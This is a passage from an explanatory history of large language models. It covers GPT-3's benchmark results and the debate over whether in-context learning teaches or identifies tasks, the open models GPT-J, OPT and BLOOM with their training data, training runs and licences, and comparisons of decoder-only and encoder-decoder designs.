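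SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks. On the official test set, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, against 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT-Large and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned model. GPT-3 was about 500 times the size of BERT-Large and beat it only narrowly, but it did so without fine-tuning, whereas BERT-Large had learned from 125,000 labelled examples. GPT-3 gained 11 points from its first example, but this overstates the value of a single example because 6 of those points came from one task, WiC. Every model scored 0 on WiC with no examples, although guessing would get about 50, so something probably went wrong with the answer format.

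Arithmetic scores stay near zero for most of the model sizes in the series and then jump. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly and subtracted three-digit numbers correctly 94 percent of the time, but it got only about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit problems right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, which suggests that GPT-3 was calculating rather than recalling answers. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the same. The jump looks sudden partly because the series has no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and partly because the scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit.

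Loss, by contrast, stayed close to a power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute than Kaplan and colleagues had tested, with at most a slight departure at the highest compute. Their method for predicting loss had worked, but no one could have used the loss curve to predict the size at which a model would start to add three-digit numbers.

Brown and colleagues noted that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widens as models grow, which might mean that larger models are better at learning from the prompt. The gap widens on LAMBADA and SuperGLUE, but on TriviaQA it narrows from 16 points at 13 billion parameters to 7 at 175 billion.

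OpenAI also gave GPT-3 three news articles followed by a new headline, and had it write the story. About 80 people in the United States then tried to distinguish its articles, each around 200 words long, from those written by humans. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 76 percent for articles written by the 125-million-parameter model.

### Where fine-tuned models stayed ahead

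GPT-3 scored well below fine-tuned models on most reading comprehension tests. It scored 46.8 percent on RACE-h, a set of questions from high-school English exams, while the best fine-tuned model scored 90.0. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, GPT-3 scored 36.5 and the best fine-tuned model 89.1. GPT-3 scored 69.8 on SQuAD 2.0, where BERT had scored 83.1 two years earlier.

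WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, no better than chance, while BERT-Large scored 69.6 percent. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings of the task with GPT-3, without success. On the hardest round of ANLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 scored 40 percent, and every smaller model stayed close to the 33 percent expected from guessing.

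Brown and colleagues noticed that many of the tasks GPT-3 did poorly on involve comparing two sentences. This fits Devlin and colleagues' objection to left-to-right models, because GPT-3 represents the first sentence without any information from the second. The pattern doesn't prove the objection right, because the fine-tuned models also had thousands of labelled examples to learn from.

All eight models failed at reversing words, such as turning "stcejbo" into "objects". GPT-3 got 0.4 percent right even with 100 examples. The tokeniser is a likely cause, because the model receives pieces of words and has no direct access to their letters.

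### Does a prompt teach a task or identify one?

Whether a prompt can teach a model a new task, or only call up tasks it learned in training, matters to anyone who wants to list the model's abilities in advance. A thorough enough set of tests could in principle find every task learned in training, but no fixed list would be complete if prompts can also teach new ones.

GPT-3's translation scores are good evidence that an example in the prompt helps the model identify a task it has already learned. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, GPT-3 scored 19.9 for Romanian to English with only an instruction and 38.6 with one translated sentence as an example. One sentence is too little to learn Romanian from, so the model must have learned to translate during training.

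GPT-3's results on scrambled words are evidence that it can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues had it remove symbols from words and restore words whose letters had been rotated, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". On the rotated words, it got 4 percent right with only an instruction and 38 percent with 100 examples. Such puzzles are unlikely to occur in the training text, though they could not rule it out.

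A 2021 theory by Xie and colleagues treats the whole process as identification. On this view, the model behaves as if it were working out which task it is in:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, new input) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks the model could be doing. Suppose that, before any examples, a model gives a 90 percent probability to the task "is this review positive?" and 10 percent to "does the guest complain about noise?" The prompt then labels the review "Lovely room, but the lift clanked all night" as "yes". If "yes" has a probability of 95 percent under the noise task and 50 percent under the other, this example nearly doubles the odds of the noise task. Five such examples raise its probability from 10 to 73 percent, and ten raise it to 99 percent. The model then answers almost entirely according to the noise task, which it could already do before it saw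 the examples.

Min and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known evidence for this side. They replaced the labels in few-shot prompts with random ones, so "The bed was filthy" might be labeled "positive". Accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks fell only slightly. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) interprets this to mean that models rely mostly on the format of the examples and the set of possible labels, and less on which label belongs to which input.

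I think this is strong evidence about familiar tasks and weak evidence about any others.

A model that can already judge reviews doesn't need correct labels. But if the task were to label reviews "blue" when they mention breakfast and "green" otherwise, the model could learn the rule only from correct labels.

Later work split the question accordingly. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes research from 2023 that separates task recognition, which works even without correct labels, from task learning, in which a model picks up a link between inputs and labels that it could not have learned in training. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) places combining known rules between selecting a familiar task and inferring a new rule. Removing symbols from a word probably belongs in this middle category, since GPT-3 could already spell "summer" and copy text. As evidence that models can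 infer new rules, the survey cites controlled experiments in which they worked out mathematical functions they had not seen in training. These experiments show that such learning is possible, but they don't establish how much of it happened in GPT-3.

Olsson and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic looked for the mechanism inside the network and described induction heads, attention operations that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "den" followed "Lei" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "den" more likely after the next "Lei", even if "Leiden" never appeared in training. These heads form early in training, around when models become much better at using earlier text. The evidence that they cause the improvement is strong for small models made only of attention layers, but mostly correlational for large ones. Induction heads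 also don't settle the dispute, because they take new information from the prompt, which is more than identifying a task, but do so by a fixed copying rule learned in training.

Evidence from 2026 gives some reason for caution about how much examples teach a model. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* cites a study in which a language model controlling a robot directly did no better overall after one demonstration. *Beyond Prediction* also questions the usual test of whether the model's next answer is right. If every review labelled "noise" in a prompt also mentions the street, a model could answer correctly by looking for either noise or the street, and its score would not show which rule it had picked up. *Beyond Prediction* therefore defines the task in advance, tests which parts of the definition a model recovers, and checks that the examples fit only one definition.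 By that standard, most of GPT-3's few-shot scores are compatible with the examples either teaching the model a task or helping it identify one it already knew.

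## GPT-J, OPT and BLOOM, 2021–2022

Researchers who wanted to settle such questions about GPT-3 could not examine its parameters, training text or training code, because OpenAI kept them private and sold access through an interface that took in text and returned text. OpenAI also did not tell customers how large the models on sale were. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) assumed that the second largest, Curie, had 13 billion parameters. In later tests by EleutherAI, the group behind the paper, Curie scored about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the assumed size was probably twice the true one.

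Three groups built public alternatives. EleutherAI released GPT-J in June 2021, Meta released OPT in May 2022, and BigScience, an international research project, released BLOOM in July 2022.

### The Pile

EleutherAI needed its own training text. Gao and colleagues assembled the Pile, 825 GiB (about 886 billion bytes) of mainly English text from 22 sources. They expected a mixture of many smaller, well-chosen collections to give a model broader knowledge than Common Crawl would on its own. The result looks very different from GPT-3's training mix:

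| Kind of text | GPT-3 | The Pile | Sources in the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 82% | 28.1% | Common Crawl 18.1%, OpenWebText2 10.0% |
| Research papers and abstracts | – | 27.1% | PubMed Central 14.4%, physics, maths and computing preprints 9.0%, PubMed abstracts 3.1%, philosophy papers 0.4%, US health-research grants 0.3% |
| Books | 16% | 15.0% | Books3 12.1%, Project Gutenberg 2.2%, BookCorpus2 0.8% |
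| Code and question-and-answer sites | – | 12.7% | GitHub 7.6%, Stack Exchange 5.1% |
| Law and patents | – | 9.8% | US court opinions 6.1%, patent backgrounds 3.7% |
| Conversation, speech and email | – | 4.5% | Film subtitles 1.6%, Ubuntu chat logs 0.9%, European Parliament 0.7%, Hacker News 0.6%, YouTube subtitles 0.6%, Enron emails 0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 1.5% | English Wikipedia |
| Maths exercises | – | 1.2% | DeepMind Mathematics |

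A dash means that Brown and colleagues listed no separate source of that kind. GPT-3's web pages must have included some code, since it could write code without a dedicated code collection. Gao and colleagues added GitHub because of that ability, and maths exercises because language models were bad at maths. Like OpenAI, they repeated the sources they considered better. One run through the Pile covers its Common Crawl pages once, most of the research papers twice and Wikipedia three times. Books3, a copy of the library of a private file-sharing site, later figured in lawsuits over books in training data.

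Gao and colleagues trained models of GPT-2's size on the Pile, on raw Common Crawl and on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Unsurprisingly, the model trained on the Pile predicted every part of the Pile best, but it also did better on separate benchmark tasks.

They proposed the Pile as a test as well. To compare models with different tokenisers, they converted the loss per token to bits per byte:

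bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × loss / ln 2

GPT-2's tokeniser produces 0.293 tokens per byte of the Pile, so a loss of 2.0 per token becomes 0.293 × 2.0 / 0.693, or about 0.85 bits per byte. A tokeniser with longer tokens gives a higher loss per token but fewer tokens per byte, and the two effects offset each other. On this measure GPT-3 did poorly on several kinds of text that OpenAI had not specifically collected, including academic writing.

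### GPT-J

Aran Komatsuzaki proposed and designed GPT-J, Ben Wang wrote the code, and Google lent the TPU chips. The model has 28 layers, a vector length of 4,096 and 6.05 billion parameters. It trained on 402 billion tokens in about five weeks. The Pile contains roughly 395 billion tokens, counting repeated text, so GPT-J went through it about once. GPT-J trained on 66 tokens per parameter, compared with 45 for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3.

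GPT-J differs from GPT-3 in how it represents the order of words. GPT-3 adds position information to each token's vector before the first layer. GPT-J uses rotary position embeddings, a method that Su and colleagues published in 2021, which work inside the attention step. The program treats two numbers from a query as a point on a plane and turns the point through an angle proportional to the token's position. It does the same to the key. Suppose the angle is 10 degrees per position. A query at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40, so the angle between them changes by 30 degrees. At positions 107 and 104 it also changes by 30. The match score therefore reflects how far apart the two tokens are, wherever they stand in the text:

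(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_(n−m) k)

Here R_m is the rotation for position m. Different pairs of numbers rotate at different speeds, so some are sensitive to small distances and others to large ones. GPT-J rotates 64 of the 256 numbers in each query and key. Komatsuzaki credited the method with slightly better performance.

The other change was for speed. In GPT-3 the feed-forward step works on the output of the attention step, while GPT-J runs the two in parallel on the same input. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer turns its input x into its output y as follows:

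GPT-3: u = x + Attention(x), then y = u + FeedForward(u)

GPT-J: y = x + Attention(x) + FeedForward(x)

A model this size has its matrices split across many chips, which must exchange partial results each time the program adds a step's output to the running total. The parallel layout needs one exchange per layer in the forward pass instead of two. *GPT NeoX 20B*, a report on a later EleutherAI model, says this made training about 15 percent faster, with about the same loss early in training as the usual order.

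The Hugging Face model card *GPT-J 6B* compares GPT-J with other models on LAMBADA and three other zero-shot tests. Winogrande requires a model to identify what a pronoun refers to, HellaSwag to choose the most sensible continuation, and PIQA to choose the better way to do an everyday physical task.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
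| GPT-Neo 2.7B (EleutherAI) | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 62.2% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 67.1% | 62.3% | 62.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.5 × 10²² | 69.7% | 65.3% | 66.1% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 1.2 × 10²² | 70.3% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 78.0% |
| Curie (sold by OpenAI) | unknown | 69.3% | 65.6% | 68.5% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 72.5% | 67.9% | 70.9% | 78.5% |

GPT-J came within 1.5 points of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on every test and beat it on one, with 10 percent fewer parameters and 25 percent more training compute. OpenAI tested that GPT-3 model itself, with its own prompts. OpenAI's Curie is a fairer comparison because EleutherAI ran the same test program on GPT-J and Curie. GPT-J was 2.4 points behind Curie on HellaSwag and closer on the other tests. Either model's training text may also have included some test questions, since EleutherAI had not removed them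 from the Pile and OpenAI's attempt to remove them had a bug.

Komatsuzaki's announcement included samples of GPT-J's output. In one, GPT-J answered every arithmetic question correctly, including −2 + 0.0899. It had written nearly all the questions itself, in wording much like that of the maths exercises in the Pile, so the sample is weak evidence of general arithmetic ability. In another, it continued a list of fun facts about geese with the false claims that they are the world's biggest birds of prey and can fly at 1,000 miles per hour.

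EleutherAI released GPT-J under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The model card advises against offering the model to the public without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation, but the licence requires none of these. In 2022 EleutherAI released a 20-billion-parameter model, also trained on the Pile and under a permissive licence. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote that they believed it was the largest dense model with public parameters at the time. They found that it gained far more from five worked examples than GPT-3 models of similar size did.

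### OPT and its logbook

Meta wanted a copy of GPT-3 that other researchers could study. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) trained nine models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, following GPT-3's design closely. Two of them, with 30 and 66 billion parameters, fall between GPT-3's two largest sizes, 13 and 175 billion.

OPT's training text combined part of RoBERTa's data, part of the Pile, and Reddit discussions. Zhang and colleagues kept only the longest chain of replies from each Reddit thread, which removed about two-thirds of the Reddit text. They also left out many parts of the Pile, including GitHub and the research papers, because some had caused sudden jumps in the size of the parameter updates in a 1.3-billion-parameter test model and they considered others unsuitable. The omitted sources make up about 61 percent of the Pile by its own weights. The remaining parts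 had so many near-duplicate documents that they warned other users about them. The final corpus had about 180 billion tokens, and they planned to train the largest model on 300 billion, or about 1.7 passes. OPT-175B therefore had the same 1.7 tokens per parameter as GPT-3, but more of its tokens were repeats.

The most unusual thing Meta published was the team's logbook of the main training run, which is 114 pages long according to a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*. The run took about two months on 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs, each performing up to 147 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP given by C ≈ 6ND would take 25 days, or 33 if the reported speed counts the operations in a second forward pass, which large runs often use to save memory.

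Broken hardware accounted for part of the difference. Staff restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software restarted it another 70 times or more. After each failure, training resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, and had to repeat the work done since then.

The loss also diverged several times, rising when it should have been falling. The parameters were stored as 16-bit numbers (float16), a format that cannot represent anything above 65,504 and rounds very small values to zero. To keep small updates from being rounded to zero, the program multiplied the loss by a scaling factor before the backward pass and divided it out afterwards. It lowered the factor whenever a result was too large for the format. When the loss diverged, the factor tended to fall towards zero while the numbers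 in the last layer grew rapidly. Zhang and colleagues then restarted from a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1, using a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment). They tried other remedies during the run, including a simpler training algorithm, which they abandoned when the loss stopped improving.

OPT's learning-rate schedule has a series of abrupt drops, whereas published schedules are usually smooth curves chosen in advance. Zhang and colleagues could not test the effect of each change without paying for another run. Comparing OPT with GPT-3 therefore means comparing two particular runs as well as two training recipes.

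On 16 standard tasks without examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. On the other three, both models' scores varied erratically with model size, probably because the tests were small (one had 56 questions). OPT fell further behind when the prompt included examples. Zhang and colleagues doubted some of these comparisons. They could not reproduce OpenAI's published scores on MultiRC, a reading test, even when they ran the test on OpenAI's own model. OPT's advantage on WiC may also be unreliable, because GPT-3's scores of 0 on that task are strange.

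OPT and OpenAI's Davinci differed more on tests of offensive language. Given a few examples, OPT was much better at recognising racist and sexist statements, scoring 0.76 against Davinci's 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it was also more likely to produce toxic text. Zhang and colleagues suspected that both results came from the unmoderated Reddit discussions in OPT's training data. They also suspected, but could not check, that OpenAI had added safety controls to the version of GPT-3 it sold.

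OPT handled direct instructions badly, often writing a conversation that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. Zhang and colleagues considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and set the release terms accordingly. Anyone could download the models up to 66 billion parameters, while researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could request the largest one under a non-commercial licence. According to *GPT-Free*, a report on the release, these terms excluded military researchers and people working with biometric or surveillance data. The largest model runs on 16 Nvidia V100 GPUs, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, so a well-equipped university laboratory could use it.

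### BLOOM and the ROOTS corpus

GPT-J and OPT were trained mostly on English text. BigScience set out to build a model for many languages and to keep a public record of how its members made each decision. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and French researchers in natural language processing started the project with a grant of time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris funded by the French government. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries eventually registered, and they divided the work among 30 groups, on subjects from tokenisation to law.

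*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) objected to how earlier developers had selected text. OpenAI had used Reddit votes to choose web pages, and research it cites found that models trained on such pages favour American views. A word list meant to remove pornography from another corpus had also removed text about LGBTQ people and text in African American English. BigScience wanted people who knew each language to choose the sources for that language.

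BigScience began BLOOM's training corpus with eight of the most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, it expanded Swahili to the whole Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and supervise their processing. Volunteers listed 252 sources at a series of hackathons. These sources alone were too small for a model of BLOOM's size, so the project added code from GitHub and web pages from OSCAR, a collection based on Common Crawl. OSCAR made up 38 percent of the final corpus.

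Fluent speakers then set the filters for each language to remove spam and broken text and keep anything "written by humans for humans", whether or not it resembled Wikipedia. Staff asked some owners for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and ran a program over the OSCAR text to remove identifying details such as social security numbers. They kept the sources separate until late so they could follow each owner's terms. BigScience had hoped to set up a permanent international body to govern the data, but did not fully manage it before training started.

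The resulting corpus, ROOTS, has 498 datasets and 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) documents it in detail. Licences, privacy risks and agreements with owners limited BigScience to publishing 223 of the datasets, but researchers could apply for access to the rest.

The languages are very unequally represented. English makes up 30 percent of the bytes, Chinese 16, French 13, and Spanish and code 11 each. The Niger-Congo languages together account for about 0.03 percent, and Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, less than a short novel. Local experts could choose good sources in these languages but couldn't make up for the shortage of text.

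Most of BLOOM's design was conventional. After comparing several architectures, BigScience chose a decoder-only model, with 70 layers and a vector length of 14,336. BLOOM tracked word order with ALiBi, which lowers each attention score according to the distance between the two tokens. In BigScience's tests on models of 1.3 billion parameters, ALiBi worked better than the rotary method used in GPT-J.

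BLOOM's vocabulary has 250,680 tokens, about five times as many as GPT-3's, so that words in languages other than English do not break into too many pieces. The embedding table has 3.6 billion of the model's 176 billion parameters, about 2 percent. In the smallest BLOOM model, which has 559 million parameters, the table accounts for 46 percent.

Training BLOOM took about three and a half months on 384 A100 GPUs and went far more smoothly than training OPT. One or two GPUs failed each week, and spare machines took over automatically. The loss jumped only once and quickly recovered. Using the bfloat16 number format probably helped, since it is less precise than float16 but can represent much larger numbers. BigScience chose it because a 104-billion-parameter model had diverged beyond recovery in earlier tests with float16. BLOOM's peak learning rate was also only half that of OPT-175B.

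BigScience planned to train BLOOM on a single pass through ROOTS, or 341 billion tokens. During training, DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which concluded that developers were using too little text for models of this size. BigScience then extended the run by 25 billion repeated tokens, or 7 percent, to 366 billion. This raised the ratio only from 1.9 to 2.1 tokens per parameter, well short of the roughly 20 that DeepMind's results pointed to.

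Le Scao and colleagues estimate that BLOOM's final training run caused about 37 percent of the carbon emissions from the project's computing, with the rest coming from test runs, evaluation and other work. Zhang and colleagues put OPT's total emissions at about twice those of its final run. Estimating a project's compute from the parameters and training tokens of its released model may therefore miss half the total or more.

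BLOOM's licence lets anyone download and use the model for free, including commercially, except for 13 prohibited uses. The restrictions also apply to models made by fine-tuning BLOOM or by training on its outputs. BigScience opened its largest model to far more people than Meta did, but it had to rely on users to keep to the terms because it could not take back downloaded copies.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-J | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
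|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 300 billion | 402 billion | 300 billion (planned) | 366 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 66 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Who can get the parameters | Nobody outside by download | Anyone | Researchers on request | Anyone |
| Terms of use | Paid interface | Apache 2.0 | Non-commercial | 13 prohibited uses |
| Training text | Sources described | Published | Sources described | 223 of 498 datasets published |

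### HELM and the weaker scores

Developers had each chosen their own tests and prompts, so their published scores were hard to compare. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford project known as HELM, ran many models through the same procedure. It used seven kinds of measurement and 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a subject area and a language. It covered 98 of the 112 possible pairings of scenario and measurement.

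Le Scao and colleagues reported that, in HELM's English tests with five examples in the prompt, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original 2020 GPT-3 and less accurate than OPT. BLOOM was one of the best models on fairness and about average on bias, but its stated probabilities were a poor guide to whether its answers were right. Both OPT and BLOOM look weak beside the best models of 2022, and BLOOM also trailed InstructGPT, Microsoft's Turing NLG and an early Anthropic model.

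A shortage of training tokens is the most popular explanation. At about 20 tokens per parameter, models of this size would have needed around 3.5 trillion. Zhang and colleagues accepted that OPT may have been undertrained. But a general shortage can't explain why BLOOM did worse than OPT, because BLOOM processed more tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had about 20 tokens per parameter, scored roughly as well as its size would predict. Some of their tests were too small to measure such a difference reliably, so the Chinchilla result is only mild evidence against the explanation.

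Gao and colleagues' controlled experiments on small models give some evidence that data quality matters. Zhang and colleagues also suggested that PaLM, a large Google model, beat others even after allowing for its size because its data was better and more varied. The effect looks smaller in the EleutherAI models. GPT-J and GPT-3 were trained on very different mixtures of text but scored almost the same. GPT-Neo 2.7B, trained on the Pile like GPT-J, scored 3 to 7 points below the GPT-3 model of its size, so something other than the choice of text must account for much of that gap. The Reddit text in OPT's training data probably changed its behaviour, but the clearest effect was on toxicity rather than accuracy.

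Le Scao and colleagues argued that training on many languages had not hurt BLOOM's English. With one example in the prompt, BLOOM matched or beat OPT on all the SuperGLUE tasks they ran. But both models were close to guessing on most of those tasks, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. HELM, which found OPT ahead, is better evidence. Only about 110 billion of BLOOM's training tokens were English, or 0.6 per parameter, while nearly all of OPT's were. The shortage of tokens and the number of languages may therefore be largely the same explanation for BLOOM's weaker result.

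HumanEval, a set of programming problems, allows a closer comparison of smaller models. The 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM solved 7.7 percent on the first attempt, against 11.6 percent for GPT-J. The two are similar in size, with 6.0 billion parameters for BLOOM and 5.6 billion for GPT-J when embedding tables are excluded, and code made up a similar share of their training text. The smaller BLOOM was trained on 15 percent fewer tokens and somewhat less code. That difference seems too small to lower the score by a third, so training on 46 languages may well have contributed. The full BLOOM solved 15.5 percent, practically the same as GPT-NeoX-20B, which has a ninth as many parameters.

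BLOOM, however, summarised texts in several languages better than OPT, and it translated Swahili into English better than a specialised translation model with 615 million parameters. Although ROOTS contained no Galician, BLOOM could translate from it, presumably because Galician resembles Portuguese. Its translation to and from Yoruba was very poor.

BLOOM's design may also have lowered its scores. BigScience added a rescaling step after the embedding table to keep training stable, even though the step reduced zero-shot performance in its own tests. Le Scao and colleagues later thought that bfloat16 might have made the step unnecessary.

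Further training with written instructions produced BLOOMZ, which had considerably better zero-shot scores than BLOOM. The original model had done little better than guessing on a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. The extra training used at most 13 billion tokens, less than 4 percent of what BLOOM had already processed. BLOOM also scored low on some tasks because it kept writing after it had answered. Its translations of English dialogue into French were often good, but its BLEU score was only 5.7 until the extra text was cut off, which raised it to 37.6.

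## Why the decoder-only design spread

GPT-J, OPT and BLOOM all used GPT-3's decoder-only design, although BERT's encoder and the encoder-decoder of Google's T5 had both set records before GPT-3 appeared. Researchers have offered five main reasons. A decoder-only model learns from every token, can treat any task as text to continue, and needs less computation to generate text because it can reuse earlier calculations. A single stack is also simpler to scale, and GPT-3's success drew people and software to its design. Most of these are good reasons to choose a decoder-only model over BERT, but much weaker reasons to choose one over T5.

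### T5 and its comparison of layouts

BERT needed a new output layer for each kind of task. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by giving every task text as input and text as output. For translation, its model, T5, receives "translate English to German: That is good." and has to write "Das ist gut." For MNLI, it receives the premise "I hate pigeons." and the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity." and has to write "entailment".

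T5's pre-training resembles BERT's in that the model learns to fill in missing text. In "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the training program might replace "for inviting" and "last" with two different markers. The encoder processes the altered sentence, and the decoder outputs only each missing piece after its marker. This keeps the output short, which reduces the computation needed for training.

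The training text, C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), came from Common Crawl's April 2019 data. Raffel and colleagues kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences, a word from an obscenity list, or a curly bracket, which usually meant computer code. They also removed repeated passages and any text that a language detector rated less than 99 percent likely to be English. The language check alone left 6.1 terabytes, and the other filters cut this to about 750 gigabytes. A small model trained on the fully filtered text scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE, compared with 68.0 for one trained on the 6.1 terabytes. The finished T5 models range from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, according to *mT5* (2020), which describes a multilingual version.

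Raffel and colleagues also compared the layouts directly. They had to decide what counted as a fair match, because an encoder-decoder and a decoder-only model cannot match in both parameter count and computation. Suppose a task has 100 tokens of input and 100 of output. A decoder-only model runs all 200 through its one stack. An encoder-decoder with two stacks of that size runs 100 tokens through each, so it does the same amount of computation with twice as many parameters.

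They therefore trained several versions, including a prefix decoder, which is a decoder-only network with a different attention mask. Input tokens can all attend to one another, while each output token can attend only to the tokens before it. The basic stack was the size of BERT-Base, and they fine-tuned every model before testing it.

| Layout | Parameters (relative) | Compute (relative) | GLUE, trained to fill gaps | GLUE, trained to continue text | SuperGLUE, trained to fill gaps | SuperGLUE, trained to continue text |
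|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 2 | 1 | 83.3 | 79.6 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Encoder-decoder, both stacks sharing parameters | 1 | 1 | 82.8 | 79.6 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Encoder-decoder, half the layers | 1 | ½ | 80.9 | 78.7 | 68.4 | 64.1 |
| Prefix decoder | 1 | 1 | 81.8 | 79.7 | 68.1 | 64.9 |
| Ordinary decoder | 1 | 1 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 55.0 | 56.5 |

The ordinary decoder, the design GPT-3 uses, came last by a wide margin, even behind an encoder-decoder that used half the compute. Ten repeated runs of the standard model varied by only a few tenths of a point, so the gap is not due to chance. The prefix decoder, which differs from the ordinary decoder only in its mask, closed most of the gap. This is good evidence for Devlin and colleagues' objection to left-to-right models, and it suggests that seeing the input in both directions matters more than having a second stack. But the models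 were small, and each was fine-tuned for its tasks, a step that GPT-3 was meant to make unnecessary.

### Predictions, prompts and caching

During training, an ordinary decoder predicts a token at every position, while BERT does so at only 15 percent. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated this share for their own models, which processed 626 tokens at a time. Next-token training counted all 626 towards the loss. A prefix decoder or encoder-decoder that continues text can't count the tokens it receives as input, so it counted half on average. T5's gap-filling counted about 114, or 18 percent. Over 168 billion tokens, that gives 168 billion predictions for next-token training, 84 billion for the models that continue a given input, and about 31 billion for gap-filling.

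The number of predictions a model makes during training is a poor guide to what it learns. In Raffel and colleagues' table, the encoder-decoder trained to fill gaps in text scored seven points higher on SuperGLUE than the one trained to continue text, despite making far fewer predictions.

The second argument, that any task can become text to continue, explains why BERT became less popular. BERT returns one output per input token, which makes it awkward for writing a summary or a translation. T5 also turns every task into text. Its disadvantage appears only before fine-tuning, because a model trained to fill gaps doesn't naturally answer a prompt. Wang and colleagues tested models trained to fill gaps halfway through pre-training. These models scored 35 to 38 percent on a collection of tasks where random guessing scores 33, while a decoder trained to predict the next token scored 42. A decoder-only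 model can therefore be prompted as soon as pre-training ends, while T5 needs another round of training first.

Caching lets a decoder reuse its results for earlier tokens. Given the five tokens of "Leiden is beautiful in", the decoder predicts "summer", and the program adds it to the text. The backward-looking mask prevents the results for the first five tokens from depending on "summer", so they are still correct when the model predicts the next token. The program has stored those tokens' keys and values from every layer, so it runs only "summer" through the network, compares its query with the stored keys, and predicts the full stop.

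With the cache, these two predictions take six runs of a token through the network, five for the prompt and one for "summer", instead of eleven. The difference grows with the length of the text. A 100-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,099 runs with a cache and 104,950 without, about 95 times as many. However, the cache takes up memory. GPT-3's cache holds a key and a value for each token in every layer, which in 16-bit numbers can take 4.7 megabytes per token, or nearly 10 gigabytes for a full context.

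BERT can't reuse earlier results this way because its mask lets every token draw on every other. Adding "summer" changes the vector for "is", so the program has to recompute the whole sentence each time. An encoder-decoder can cache almost as well as a decoder-only model, because its encoder processes the input once and its decoder can reuse earlier results as GPT-3 does. But if the encoder handles everything said so far in a long conversation, each new message changes the vectors of all the earlier ones, and the encoder has to process them again. A decoder-only chatbot can keep its cache and process only the new message.

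### BigScience's experiment

By 2021, GPT-3 had made decoder-only models popular for zero-shot use, but T0, a version of T5 fine-tuned on many tasks at once, had beaten decoder-only models ten times its size on zero-shot tests. Wang and colleagues ran the comparison to help BigScience choose a design for BLOOM.

Wang et al. (2022) trained six models, using each of three architectures (an ordinary decoder, a prefix decoder and an encoder-decoder) once to continue text and once to fill gaps. Every model processed 168 billion tokens of C4. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, which kept the computation roughly equal. By the estimate C ≈ 6ND, each decoder took about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about as much as the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

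Wang and colleagues tested the models straight after pre-training and again after multitask fine-tuning on 13 billion tokens of labelled tasks written as prompts. They used two collections of test tasks. EleutherAI's has about 30 tasks, each with one prompt in the style of GPT-3's. T0's has 11 datasets, each with several prompts that volunteers wrote to sound natural.

| Layout | Training task | EleutherAI tasks, pre-training only | EleutherAI tasks, after fine-tuning | T0 tasks, after fine-tuning |
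|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | Continue text | 44.2 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Prefix decoder | Continue text | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Continue text | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
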